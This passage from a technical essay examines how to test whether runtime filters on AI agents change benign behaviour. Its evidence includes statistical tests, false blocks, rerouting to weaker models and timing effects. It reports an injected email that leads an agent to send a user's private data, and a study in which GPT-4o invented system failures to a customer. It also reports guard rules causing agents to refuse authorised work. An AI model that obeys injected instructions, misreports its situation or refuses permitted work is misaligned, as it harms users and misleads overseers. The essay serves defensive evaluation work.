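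Testers may also want to stop early, because every run costs money. Checking an ordinary test after each run and stopping at the first favourable result inflates the error rate. The sequential probability ratio test, which Bhardwaj applies to agents, is designed for repeated checking. It compares two hypotheses, such as a success rate of 90% and one of 80%. Each success adds $\ln(0.8/0.9) \approx -0.12$ to a running total, and each failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1) \approx 0.69$. With error rates of 5% and 10%, the agent passes once the total falls to −2.25 and fails once it reaches 2.89. An agent that never fails passes after 20 runs, while one with a true rate of 90% takes about 50 on average to reach a decision.

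This version compares one agent's success rate with a fixed threshold. If the tester sets that threshold from an estimate of the unfiltered success rate, the test doesn't account for the uncertainty in the estimate. A sequential test of a filter should instead track the losses and gains in paired runs.

### Two comparisons from filter research

Ray also tested how well the 23 judge models from the calibration experiment distinguish violations from harmless instructions. AUC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen violation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless instruction. Ray compared the AUC of the other 22 judges with that of Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge, which scored 0.813, using a preset equivalence margin of 0.05.

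None of the 22 comparisons showed a judge to be equivalent to the reference or better than it. Only Llama-3.1-8B appeared worse, and that result depended on how Ray corrected for multiple comparisons. Ray had 132 items, but even detecting a difference of 0.05 would have taken about 269 to 1,977, depending on the judge. Some of the judges may well be equivalent to the reference, but the sample was too small to show it.

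Equivalent AUCs would not have shown that the judges were interchangeable. Three of them had AUCs close to 0.81, but their trade-offs between misses and false blocks looked different at low rates of false blocks. Replacing one with another could change how often the filter interrupts ordinary work.

The other comparison uses production traffic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added classifiers to Anthropic's Claude that check inputs and outputs for information about chemical weapons. The share of refused requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. They present this rise as acceptable for deployment, which is different from claiming that behaviour is unchanged. The rise would fall within a margin of 1 point if its whole confidence interval did, but it could not fall within a margin of 0.25 points because the estimate itself is larger than that.

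An average over all traffic can also hide a large effect on a few people. The classifiers target one subject, so chemistry students probably receive more than their share of the extra refusals. If 1% of requests were about chemistry and accounted for the whole rise, the refusal rate for those requests would go up by 38 points. Some of the extra refusals may have been correct, since production traffic can include requests that the classifiers should stop. An equivalence test for such a filter should therefore also cover harmless requests close to the forbidden subject and set a separate margin for them.

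### Comparing whole traces

A two-sample test on traces can find changes that success rates miss. It checks whether the filtered and unfiltered runs could have come from the same distribution. Let the distance between two traces be 1 minus their tool sequence similarity. One suitable statistic is

$$D = 2\,\bar d(\text{with}, \text{without}) - \bar d(\text{with}, \text{with}) - \bar d(\text{without}, \text{without}),$$

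where $\bar d$ is the average distance between runs of the same task. The last two terms subtract the background variation. If runs within each group have an average similarity of 0.87 and runs from different groups 0.80, then $D = 2(0.20) - 0.13 - 0.13 = 0.14$. To judge whether this could be chance, the tester shuffles the labels "with" and "without" among the runs of each task many times. The $p$-value is the share of shuffles that give a $D$ at least as large.

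Bhardwaj condenses each trace into a fingerprint of 14 numbers. They include how often the agent used each tool, the number of steps, the length of the output, any errors and recoveries, and the cost. Hotelling's test then compares the average fingerprints $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_2$ of two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs:

$$T^2 = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\,(\bar f_1 - \bar f_2)^\top S^{-1} (\bar f_1 - \bar f_2).$$

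The matrix $S$ records how much the features vary, and vary together, within the groups. A change of one step counts for more when the agent nearly always takes the same number of steps than when the number varies widely.

Bhardwaj's experiments comprised 7,605 trials with five models in three settings: online shopping, customer support and writing code. In the comparison of test methods, fingerprints detected behavioural changes 86% of the time, against 0% for tests of the pass rate. (Elsewhere the paper gives 79% for fingerprints.)

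These figures do not show that fingerprints are better at finding harmful changes. The pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so 0% was the correct result for a test of the pass rate. Bhardwaj also hadn't yet planted any known faults, so we can't tell how many of the 86% were real changes rather than false alarms. Running the fingerprint test on two batches of unfiltered runs would give the false-alarm rate, and adding a filter with a known defect would give the detection rate.

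Fingerprints also discard information that matters to users. In the invoice task, the second email would change the fingerprint by lengthening the trace and raising the share of email calls. But the fingerprint contains no recipients or amounts, so a payment of 200 to the wrong supplier could look the same as the correct one. It counts tool calls without recording their order, so sending the receipt before making the payment could also go unnoticed. Hotelling's test compares only averages, so a filter that shortened half the runs and lengthened the other half might also pass.

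Other differences are easy to detect but harmless. Given enough runs, a trace test will detect a slightly longer closing message or an extra look at the inbox. Cost is one of the features, and Bhardwaj's definition of it can include response time, so a filter that only adds a short delay could produce a significant result. After any significant result, a developer has to find out which features changed and read some of the traces.

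A non-significant result from a trace test does not prove equivalence either. To show equivalence, the tester would need to set a margin for $D$ in advance and find that the upper end of $D$'s confidence interval lies below that margin. Such a margin is hard to justify because few users could say how much edit distance they would accept. Margins for particular events, such as duplicate emails or payments to the wrong recipient, are easier to defend.

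## What changes after the filter intervenes

A statistical test can show that benign tasks succeed less often with a filter, but not how the filter causes the failures. An agent reads the result of every call it makes, so a single false block can change every later step. Filters can also cause changes without blocking anything, and a log of blocked calls won't show them.

### One false block in the invoice task

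Suppose the office assistant has read the inbox and paid the supplier. It then tries to email the receipt, but the filter wrongly blocks the email. The assistant reads an error such as "call not executed" instead of a confirmation. It may then do one of the following, or several in turn.

| What the assistant does next | Example | Observation that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | It sends the same email again | Number of attempts per distinct action |
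| Takes another route | It emails the receipt to the user, to forward | Calls that don't occur in unfiltered runs of the task |
| Gives up | It stops, with the supplier paid but without a receipt | A checklist of the task's parts, compared with the final state |
| Misreports | It tells the user that the mail server is down | The closing message, compared with the log of denials |

Agents often retry a blocked call when the error gives no reason. In one arm of Sankar and colleagues' experiment, an agent whose call was denied received only a notice that the call had not run. In that arm, the model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts at each.

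The evidence on misreporting comes from much harsher conditions. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) had GPT-4o play a bank's agent that had to help with billing but could not open the billing page. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The experimenters then removed the agent's honest options step by step. In 420 turns at the milder settings, they counted no invented system failures, because the agent could still redirect the customer or step out of its role. (At the strictest of these settings, the agent did cite "audit restrictions" that were not in its instructions, but they evidently did not count this.) Once they had removed the billing data and forbidden the agent to break character, it invented causes, such as a slow hand-off between two software modules, in six of eight long sessions.

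This has little bearing on legitimate tasks. The rules forbade what the customer wanted, the customer kept pressing, and only one model, from 2024, was tested. After an ordinary false block, an agent can tell the user that a filter stopped the email. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that normal company guardrails combined with a server failure would put an agent in the same position, but they didn't test this with ordinary customers. Still, their results suggest that developers shouldn't forbid an agent to mention that a filter blocked it.

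### Why unfiltered runs cannot predict the response

Ray proves that recordings of unfiltered runs can't show how an agent will respond to a block. The proof uses two systems, A and B, that each make two proposals. The judge gives every proposal the same score, and the first proposal is a violation with probability $q$. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always compliant in both systems. If the gate blocks it, the second is still compliant in A, but in B it is a violation with probability $p$.

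Without a gate, nothing ever blocks a proposal, so A and B produce the same traces with the same probabilities. The judge's scores are also identical. Now suppose that a gate must prevent every violation. Since the scores don't distinguish violations from compliant actions, the gate has to block the first proposal in both systems. It can then allow A's next proposal, but it has to block B's. The expected number of compliant actions it blocks is

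$$\text{A: } 1 - q \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1 - q) + (1 - p).$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, this comes to 0.9 false blocks per run for A and 1.4 for B. Unfiltered traces and judge scores alone cannot determine which number applies, however many traces there are.

The same argument applies to benign runs. Two assistants might both complete the invoice task every time without a filter, but after a false block, one might send the receipt again while the other gives up. Recordings made without the filter contain no denials, so replaying them can't distinguish the two assistants.

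A replay can still give an upper limit on the filter's effect on the success rate. If the filter has no side effects, filtered and unfiltered runs follow the same process until it first intervenes. A filter that would intervene in 5% of unfiltered benign runs therefore can't change the success rate by more than 5 percentage points in either direction. The actual change within that range depends on how the agent responds. For a filter like the one Kekatos and colleagues replayed, which fired on 29.3% of benign runs, the limit is too high to be of much use.

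A filter tuned on single decisions can also block more than it needs to. In Ray's invented model, a block leads to a second proposal. The judge always gives this proposal the same score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked proposal had a high score and 2% of the time if it had a low one. If at most 5% of runs may end in a violation, a gate that keeps a record of what it blocked makes 0.551 false blocks per run on average, compared with 0.863 for a gate that uses only the current score and step number, and 1.137 for a gate with one fixed threshold.

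*OSGUARD* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) compared verdicts on single actions with the results of whole tasks. The best guardrail correctly classified 79.9% of 324 actions by agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent was then run on 45 tasks with harmless instructions, each with a tempting but unsafe shortcut and a safe way to finish. Without the guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, unsafe completions fell to 15 and safe completions stayed at 28. On balance, the guardrail turned two unsafe completions into failures rather than safe completions.

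### An agent with two different gates

Ray also tested gates on a live agent, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, using AgentDojo tasks in which a tool's response contained an injected instruction. A judge scored each tool call before it ran, and the gate dropped the call if the score reached a threshold. The light gate used a 7B judge with a threshold of 0.7, and the heavy gate used a 3B judge with a threshold of 0.5. Each condition had 949 episodes.

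| Tasks | Episodes | Success without a gate | Success, light gate | Success, heavy gate | Calls blocked (light / heavy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 0.382 | 0.396 | 0.375 | 32% / 91% |
| Slack | 105 | 0.219 | 0.124 | 0.162 | 35% / 60% |
| Travel | 140 | 0.107 | 0.093 | 0.064 | 0% / 62% |
| Workspace | 560 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.163 | 3% / 85% |
| All | 949 | 0.254 | 0.243 | 0.180 | 12% / 78% |

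Attacks succeeded in 45 episodes without a gate, 30 with the light gate and 4 with the heavy gate. The light gate's overall effect on task success is well within sampling error, but the heavy gate's is not.

Every episode contained an attack, so these runs were not strictly benign. The workspace tasks, which involve email and calendars, come closest because none of the 560 attacks there succeeded, even without a gate. The heavy gate still cut task success there by nearly 40%.

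The share of blocked calls poorly predicted the change in task success. The heavy gate blocked 91% of calls in banking and hardly changed success, but in workspace it blocked 85% and success fell sharply. The light gate blocked about a third of calls in both banking and Slack. Success rose by 1.4 points in banking and fell by 9.5 in Slack, although chance could explain much of that difference. Ray also tried Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge from the earlier comparison of AUCs. At its strictest setting, it blocked 35% of banking calls, and task success fell from 0.41 to 0.33, while successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9.

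Ray then reran 389 combinations of task and attack from the banking, Slack and travel sets, and compared the results pair by pair:

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded only without the gate | Attacks that succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 29 | 22 |
| Heavy | 34 | 5 |

A block can change what the agent does next, because it changes the context. Ray takes the 22 and 5 attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof of this, but the counts don't prove that blocking caused those attacks. Successful attacks also fell from 45 to 38 between the two unfiltered rounds described earlier. The travel tasks in the main experiment provide a control, because the light gate blocked nothing there, yet successful attacks went from 8 to 9 and completed tasks from 15 to 13. Some of the 22 attacks are therefore probably ordinary variation. To estimate how many, one would have to pair two unfiltered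 rounds and count the attacks that succeeded only in the later one.

For a more direct test, the tester could save the full state just before a block, then continue the run several times with the block and several times without it. All the continuations share the same history, so a consistent difference between the two groups must come from the block.

### Guard text that changes benign work

Some guards write into the agent's context instead of stopping calls. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) derives 15 rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents. One rule is not to weaken a failing test unless the task asks for a change to the test. Before the agent acts, the system loads the rules for the kind of work it is doing into the context. The system never intercepts a call, so it can't enforce the rules, and a log of blocked calls would stay empty.

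Dai and Wang ran Claude Code, with the model Claude Haiku 4.5, three times on each of 100 tasks with the rules and three times without them. Every task combined legitimate work with one step meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. Three reviewers then put each of the 300 runs with rules into one category:

| Effect of the rules | Runs | Benign work lost |
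|---|---|---|
| Safety gain only | 100 | No |
| Safety gain with benign loss | 29 | Yes |
| No attributed effect | 139 | No |
| Benign loss only | 25 | Yes |
| Safety loss only | 6 | No |
| Safety loss with benign loss | 1 | Yes |

A benign loss means that the agent left some feasible, legitimate work undone because of the rules. Three of the categories include benign losses, and since the categories don't overlap, the total is 55 runs, or 18%. Dai and Wang class the 29 runs with both a safety gain and a benign loss as beneficial, so their total of 32 adverse runs leaves out more than half of the benign losses.

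They also counted 58 over-refusals, runs in which the agent refused, skipped or abandoned work that was authorised, safe and possible. There were no over-refusals in runs without the rules. The 58 can't be added to the 55, because the same run can appear in both counts.

The agent completed all feasible benign work in 147 of 300 runs without the rules and in 126 with them, a drop of 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3. Dai and Wang see no evidence of a systematic reduction and conclude that their system preserves benign behaviour. The interval doesn't support that conclusion, because the result would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 or even 10 points. The reviewers could also see which runs contained the rules, which may have influenced how they assigned the effects.

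A tester can detect this kind of intervention by comparing the complete text the model receives with and without the guard. To measure the harm, the tester needs a list of each task's legitimate parts, like the one the reviewers had, because a task can count as complete even when one of those parts is lost.

### Rewritten arguments and used-up approvals

A filter might silently change a payment from 200 to 150 while the model's context still shows the original call. If the bank's response contains only "success", the assistant will probably tell the supplier it paid the full 200. To catch this, a tester has to compare the arguments the model proposed with those the tool received. The agent software's own log may contain only the original call.

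Ray shows when rewriting an action is better than blocking it. Suppose a gate falsely blocks a share $\alpha$ of compliant actions, and each block does 1 unit of harm. If the gate can instead replace each of these actions with a safe one that does at most $\ell \le 1$ units of harm, the average harm per compliant action falls from $\alpha$ to at most $\ell\alpha$. This assumes that a rewrite never does more harm than a block. Silently changing a payment to a partial one can do more harm than blocking it, because the assistant's email to the supplier is then also false.

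Filters that grant approvals or count usage can cause problems several steps later. In Dongol's Tool Approval example, a user named Alice approves each reply before her agent sends it, and each approval permits one email with any content. After she approves a reply, but before the agent sends it, the model follows an instruction in an untrusted email to send her private data. The filter finds a valid approval and allows this email, which uses up the approval, so the filter then denies Alice's own reply. The log contains that denial, but the mistake was allowing the earlier email. In a variant, Alice approves the exact text, so the filter denies the email containing her private data unless that data happens to match her reply.

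A network fault can also use up an approval, without any attack. Sankar and colleagues' filter marks a single-use permission as used before the tool runs. If the outcome remains unknown, the filter keeps that record and still counts the call against any quota. This prevents double payments, but a payment that never reached the bank can also count towards the quota and cause the filter to block a legitimate one later. A tester can find such cases by recording the remaining approvals and quotas after every call and comparing them with the effects in the tools' own logs.

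### Rerouting to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The user still gets an answer, so block counts and refusal rates would not show the switch.

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The announcement gives no separate rate for benign requests. The 5% figure includes sessions the classifiers correctly flagged, and it counts sessions, not requests. The rate also varies widely between users, because Anthropic routed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus.

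Anthropic's later statements give the direction of change but not a rate. When it redeployed Fable 5 after suspending access, Anthropic said a new classifier flagged benign requests more often in routine coding and debugging. For the next version, Fable 5.1, it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

One false flag can affect the rest of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a flagged conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and the classifier may then flag it again because the original request is still in the context. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so a document the agent opens can trigger the switch.

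In Anthropic's apps, a label on each reply names the model that wrote it. A tester should therefore record the model for every step, not just once per run. Otherwise, a comparison can be badly misleading. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes outside testers who couldn't readily tell which model had answered. The share of fallbacks varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

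At launch, Fable 5 also had invisible safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and decided to make them visible. According to the company's reasoning, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Even if that is true, users couldn't identify the false positives that remain. To find them, a tester would have to compare many answers with those of the same model without the safeguard, and few people outside the company can run that version.

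### Can the agent recover?

A false block matters less if the agent can correct its call and finish the task anyway. Sankar and colleagues tested this by comparing a bare denial with feedback that names the broken rule and adds a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. These are the totals for five models:

| | No filter | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
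| Denied actions that the agent later completed properly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Feedback thus recovered about half of the lost task success, although the gain over a bare denial could be chance ($p = 0.13$). Four of the five models did better with feedback, but the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse. It failed 43 tasks with feedback that it solved with bare denials. In 35 of those tasks, it received no denials during the feedback run, so the feedback can't have caused the failures. Some of the other models' gains may likewise be ordinary variation between runs.

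Most of these denials were also correct under the filter's policy, so the agent could recover by meeting a requirement it had missed. After a false block, feedback may lead the agent to try to meet a requirement it has already met. Feedback can still help if the filter allows another compliant call, such as a reworded email. The supplier would then get the receipt, but the run would contain an extra call and perhaps another question to the user.

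The filter could also propose the correction. Sankar and colleagues searched for a permitted edit to each of 252 denied actions and found one for 88, with a median search time of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of the 88 cases, the edit sent a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. The search ran only after the episodes had ended, so no agent received these edits. In 22 cases, the agent made the same correction by itself after the denial, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The edits therefore seem sensible, but the agents that found them may have had easier tasks. We won't know whether the edits would have rescued the other runs until someone supplies them to agents during live runs.

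## Delay and timing as changes in behaviour

A filter that passes every action unaltered can still delay the agent enough to make a payment late. A complete record of a run shows blocks, warnings and rewritten arguments, but it shows delay only if it includes times. A tester who normalises traces, as in the paired run of the invoice task, ignores those times and so can miss the delay.

### Adding time to the comparison

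Suppose the bank makes same-day payments until 17:00. Without the filter, the assistant's transfer reaches the bank at 16:59:58. The filter's check adds three seconds, so the transfer arrives at 17:00:01 and the supplier gets the money a day later.

Weak bisimulation can still relate the two systems, because it treats the check as an internal step that takes no time. A model without a clock must also allow either "paid today" or "paid tomorrow" as the bank's answer to any transfer, so both answers are possible with or without the filter. Comparing recorded traces may not reveal the problem either. Earlier in the day the bank gives both assistants the same answer, and if it only ever answers "accepted", the traces are identical even at 17:00.

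Timed versions of bisimulation add transitions for the passage of time. Write $s \xrightarrow{d} s'$ if the system goes from $s$ to $s'$ by letting $d$ seconds pass. Each system must then match the other's delays as well as its actions. In the weak version, internal steps may fall within a delay, but the parts must add up to the same length:

$$p \xrightarrow{d} p' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists q' :\; q \Rightarrow \xrightarrow{d_1} \Rightarrow \cdots \xrightarrow{d_n} \Rightarrow q', \quad d_1 + \cdots + d_n = d, \quad (p', q') \in R,$$

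and the same with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. In the bisimulation game, the attacker now wins by playing `transfer` immediately in the unfiltered system. The defender can't answer, because the filtered assistant has to let three seconds pass first.

Any filter whose check takes time fails this exact test, so a practical definition needs a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Write a timed trace as $(a_1, t_1)(a_2, t_2)\ldots$, with each action followed by its time. Two timed traces match up to $\varepsilon$ if they contain the same actions in the same order and

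$$|t_i - t_i'| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

In the paired run, the filter delayed the transfer by three seconds and the first email by five. Apart from the extra email, the traces match within a tolerance of 5 seconds but not 4. A limit on the delay from each check would be weaker, because small delays add up over a long run. If a developer installs two filters that each pass with a tolerance of 5 seconds, together they can delay an action by 10 seconds.

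How much delay is acceptable depends on who or what is waiting. A bank's cut-off time allows no lateness, but some users could probably tolerate a few extra seconds. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), 240 people worked with an assistant whose responses took 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay hardly affected how they used it, but those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful, so a delay might change what users think of the same text.

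### What the time of an event reveals

An observer with a clock can also learn more from the same events. Bay and Askarov (2020), in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, define an observer's knowledge as the set of starting memories consistent with what it has seen, so a smaller set means more knowledge. One of their programs loops forever if a secret number is positive, and otherwise sets a public variable to 0. Anyone who sees the variable change learns that the number isn't positive. If the loop instead counted the number down to zero, the variable would always change, and an observer without a clock would learn nothing from seeing it, while one with a clock could work out roughly how large the number was.

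In Dongol's Call Approval example, a filter's decisions create a difference of this kind. Call Approval is the variant of Tool Approval in which Alice approves the exact text of her reply. The attacker's email again tells the model to send a private value before the planned reply.

| Step | Private value differs from the reply | Private value equals the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the attacker's email | The same |
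| 2 | The agent reads Alice's approved reply | The same |
| 3 | The filter denies the injected email | The filter allows it, and the reply goes out |
| 4 | The planned reply goes out | The filter denies the planned reply, because the approval is used up |

In both cases the attacker receives one email containing Alice's reply, so an observer who sees only the events can't tell them apart. An observer who also sees when each step happens notices that the reply came one step early, and learns that the private value matches it. Dongol's reference agent, which never obeys the attacker, always sends the reply at the planned step. The filtered agent is therefore relatively secure against the first observer but not against the second. Without the filter, the agent would send the private value outright, which would leak much more.

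Dongol's step-level observer isn't stronger in every respect, because the definition compares only runs with the same number of steps. If a secret determines whether the agent takes an extra step, the definition misses the leak because it never compares the two runs. People who test filters could make a similar mistake by dropping every pair in which the filtered run has extra steps, which would probably exclude the runs with the most delay.

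Song, Cao and colleagues found in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) that the duration of a response can reveal whether a model refused a request.

### Verdicts that go out of date

Delay can also change outcomes because the environment keeps changing while the filter decides. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied this in five simulated systems that adapt to changing conditions: a network of connected devices, a cloud-resource simulator, a self-repairing online marketplace, an image-recognition service and a job scheduler. They had the same deterministic checker judge each proposed action again, unchanged, using the state eight simulation steps later. The verdict changed for 5.3% of actions in the job scheduler and 48.4% in the device network, with the other three systems in between.

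A filter's decision can be out of date by the time it takes effect, so the filter may allow an action that is no longer acceptable or block one that has become acceptable. The second error is a false block because the action is acceptable when the filter stops it.

To convert a delay into steps, Shraga and colleagues use

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\Delta}{T} \right\rceil,$$

where $\Delta$ is the time from observing the state to acting on it, and $T$ is the time between control steps. A delay of 2 seconds with a control step every 0.25 seconds gives $K = 8$.

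Since $\Delta$ includes the agent's own thinking time, an unfiltered agent also acts on old information. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), an agent took 3.75 seconds per step and a guard model added 1.57 seconds. With a control step every 0.25 seconds, the guard would raise the age of the information from 15 steps to 22. The harm from those seven extra steps depends on how quickly the rate of changed verdicts is still rising by then. In the device network, the rate was near 48% after one step and hardly rose afterwards, so extra delay might do little harm. In the marketplace, it rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight.

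Shraga and colleagues also tested a gate that estimates how long each approval will stay valid by dividing the distance from the limit by the recent change per step. If the limit on lost packets is 10%, the current loss is 6%, and the loss has been changing by about 1 percentage point per step, the estimate is about four steps. If the action would take effect later than that, the gate replaces it with a fallback. After eight steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals had expired without the gate, depending on the system, compared with 0% to 1.8% with it.

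A gate can also achieve figures this low by rejecting more actions, including some that would still have been acceptable. Shraga and colleagues checked usefulness only on the device network, where the average reward stayed at −960 with the gate but fell to −1,200 with a fixed age limit for every approval. The approvals in this experiment came from the deterministic checker, so nobody has yet tested the gate with a language model's verdicts.

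Like other replays, this one doesn't reconstruct what would have happened next, because a late action would have changed the later states. The percentages therefore measure how often verdicts go out of date, not how often a slow filter would make a task fail.

### Slow lookups and running clocks

*Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) reports a live experiment that varied only the latency of a memory lookup. Agents based on two small GPT-5 models worked through 24 security alerts, half of them reworded duplicates of earlier ones. Before each investigation, a guard looked up whether the agent had already done it. The lookups gave correct answers at every speed, but together they could take at most 100 milliseconds per turn of six alerts. When the next lookup would have exceeded that limit, the agent went ahead with the investigation without it.

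| Added delay per lookup | Lookups that fitted | Duplicate investigations, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4–1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.0–4.4 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 |

The figures are averages over five sets of alerts, and the ranges cover the two models. The result depends on the time limit. If the agent had waited for every lookup, it would have been slower, but there would have been no more duplicates than with the fast lookup. When the host skips slow checks, delay changes what the agent does. If a runtime filter's check counted towards the same limit, the office assistant might skip the lookup that would have shown the receipt had already gone out.

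Deadlines within a task can have a similar effect. *ARE* (2025) introduced Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta that simulates a phone whose clock keeps running while the agent thinks. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. Such actions count only within a tolerance window around the right time. With the models' real response times, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 8.2% of the timed tasks and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort completed none. When every action took one simulated second, they completed 26.7% and 34.4%.

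Both models date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. But the models and tasks were the same in both conditions, so the difference in scores comes from time. The experiment didn't include a filter, but a filter's delay would use up the same limited time.

The same delay can make different agents fail in different ways, or affect only some of them. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) enforced response deadlines of 0.2 and 0.5 seconds on driving models in simulation. One model kept driving and collided, while another never moved. In a separate test, the experimenters froze the camera image for up to 3 seconds at a time. Collision rates hardly changed for three of the four models, but the fourth's rose from 7% to 20% of routes.

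### Holding actions until approval

Some filters delay actions deliberately. Kairos, described in *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), holds actions when its written policy doesn't determine whether to allow them. Where possible, it gives the agent a stand-in result so that the agent can continue, much as the payment buffer did in enforcement theory. A language model or a person later releases or refuses the held actions, and can take into account what the agent did after they were held.

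Outsiders see actions in the order they are released, which can differ from the order in which the agent proposed them. If a coding agent writes a file and then fetches a web page, the fetch may go out while the write is still on hold. In the prototype, any later request that changes something outside, such as an email, first forces a decision on whatever is already on hold. The supplier therefore wouldn't get a receipt before the payment. But the payment could stay on hold until the assistant had finished writing the email, so its delay would depend partly on how long the agent's next step takes.

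Hempel and colleagues measured an added delay of about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request. These figures cover only the interception, not the time an action spends on hold or the time the language model takes to decide.

On benign AgentDojo tasks, the policy released 83% of actions without a hold. Agents completed 85.1% of the tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. Holds were more clearly associated with lower success on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, in runs that contained attacks. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their success, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Tasks with more holds may also be longer and harder, so the holds may not explain the whole drop. Both benchmarks score whether the agent completes the task, so they are unlikely to reveal an action that took effect too late to be useful.

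### A test for timing effects

The delay per call is a natural first measurement, and *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) offers a good method. It timed 10,000 calls through each filter component and 10,000 without one, using a mock model so that a real model's response times couldn't affect the results. A component that scans for text to redact took 0.24 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.01 for the baseline. Filters that run a language model are much slower. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) reports 38 milliseconds for a small local classifier and puts model judges and cloud services at about 250 to 900 milliseconds.

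The tester also needs the delay per episode, because filters differ in how many checks they make. On safe household tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the guard's own processing took practically no time with AgentSpec's fixed rules, but 22.81 seconds per episode with RoboSafe, which uses a model to reason about every action. These figures leave out any time the agent spends on retries after a block, so a tester should also compare the total time of paired runs, and report separately the pairs in which only one run finished the task.

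Comparing median delays can miss the long delays that matter most. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini took a median of 4.4 seconds to carry out a robot operator's command, and Gemini 2.5 Flash took 5.9. At the 95th percentile, GPT-4o-mini was slower, at 13.0 seconds compared with 8.5 for Gemini. Gemini would therefore miss a 10-second deadline less often, despite its slower median. Two filters can differ in the same way. Even rare slow checks can affect many runs. If each check independently has a 1 in 20 chance of being slow, about 64% of runs with 20 checks will contain at least one slow check ($1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$).

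To separate the effect of delay from the effect of the filter's decisions, the tester can add the same delay to an agent without a filter. This gives four versions to compare:

| Version | Filter's decisions | Filter's delay |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | No | No |
| Delay only | No | Yes |
| Decisions only | Yes | No |
| Full filter | Yes | Yes |

To test the effect of the filter's delay alone, the host waits before each call for as long as the filter took on a similar call. These waits include the slow cases, which a constant average delay would not reproduce. To test the effect of the filter's decisions alone, the tester needs a simulator whose clock can be stopped while the filter runs. Each comparison needs its own equivalence margin.

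All four versions are useful because delay and decisions can together cause a failure that neither causes alone. *SAFETY SENTRY* reports 1.57 seconds for a check and 3.75 seconds for an agent step. If the unfiltered assistant pays an invoice 5 seconds before the deadline, the delay alone makes the payment 1.57 seconds later, which is still on time. With the decisions alone, a false block adds one agent step of 3.75 seconds, and the retry is also on time. With the full filter, the assistant waits for the first check, takes another step and waits for a second check, so the payment is $1.57 + 3.75 + 1.57 = 6.89$ seconds later and misses the deadline.

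Tests at random times of day would rarely find this. If the unfiltered action happens at time $t$, the deadline is $L$ and the filter adds a delay $D$, the filter makes the action late only if

$$t \le L < t + D.$$

If runs finish at times spread evenly over the hour before the deadline, a delay of 1.57 seconds makes only about one run in 2,300 late. The tester should therefore set deadlines so that the unfiltered run finishes with, say, 1, 2, 5 or 10 seconds to spare, and count the late actions at each setting. The tester should do the same for logins that expire during a task, and for the host's time limit on the check itself, because the host may block the action or skip the check when that limit runs out.

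### The price of constant time

If response times could reveal something private, a developer can pad every response to the same length of time, which must be long enough to cover the slow cases. Padding GPT-4o-mini's robot commands to their 95th percentile would raise the typical response time from 4.4 seconds to 13.0. One response in 20 would still take longer and stand out. Hiding those too requires an upper limit on response time, and the filter must then block or skip any check that exceeds it.

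Padding also makes benign behaviour harder to preserve. It hides timing differences between filtered runs by making nearly all of them slower than they would be without the filter, so more of them will miss a deadline.

In Call Approval, padding each check wouldn't remove the leak. Both runs contain two checks, and padding makes the checks equally long, but the reply still goes out one step earlier when it matches the private value. To hide this, the filter would have to hold an early reply until the planned one was due.

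## Rare inputs and what a clean test result can rule out

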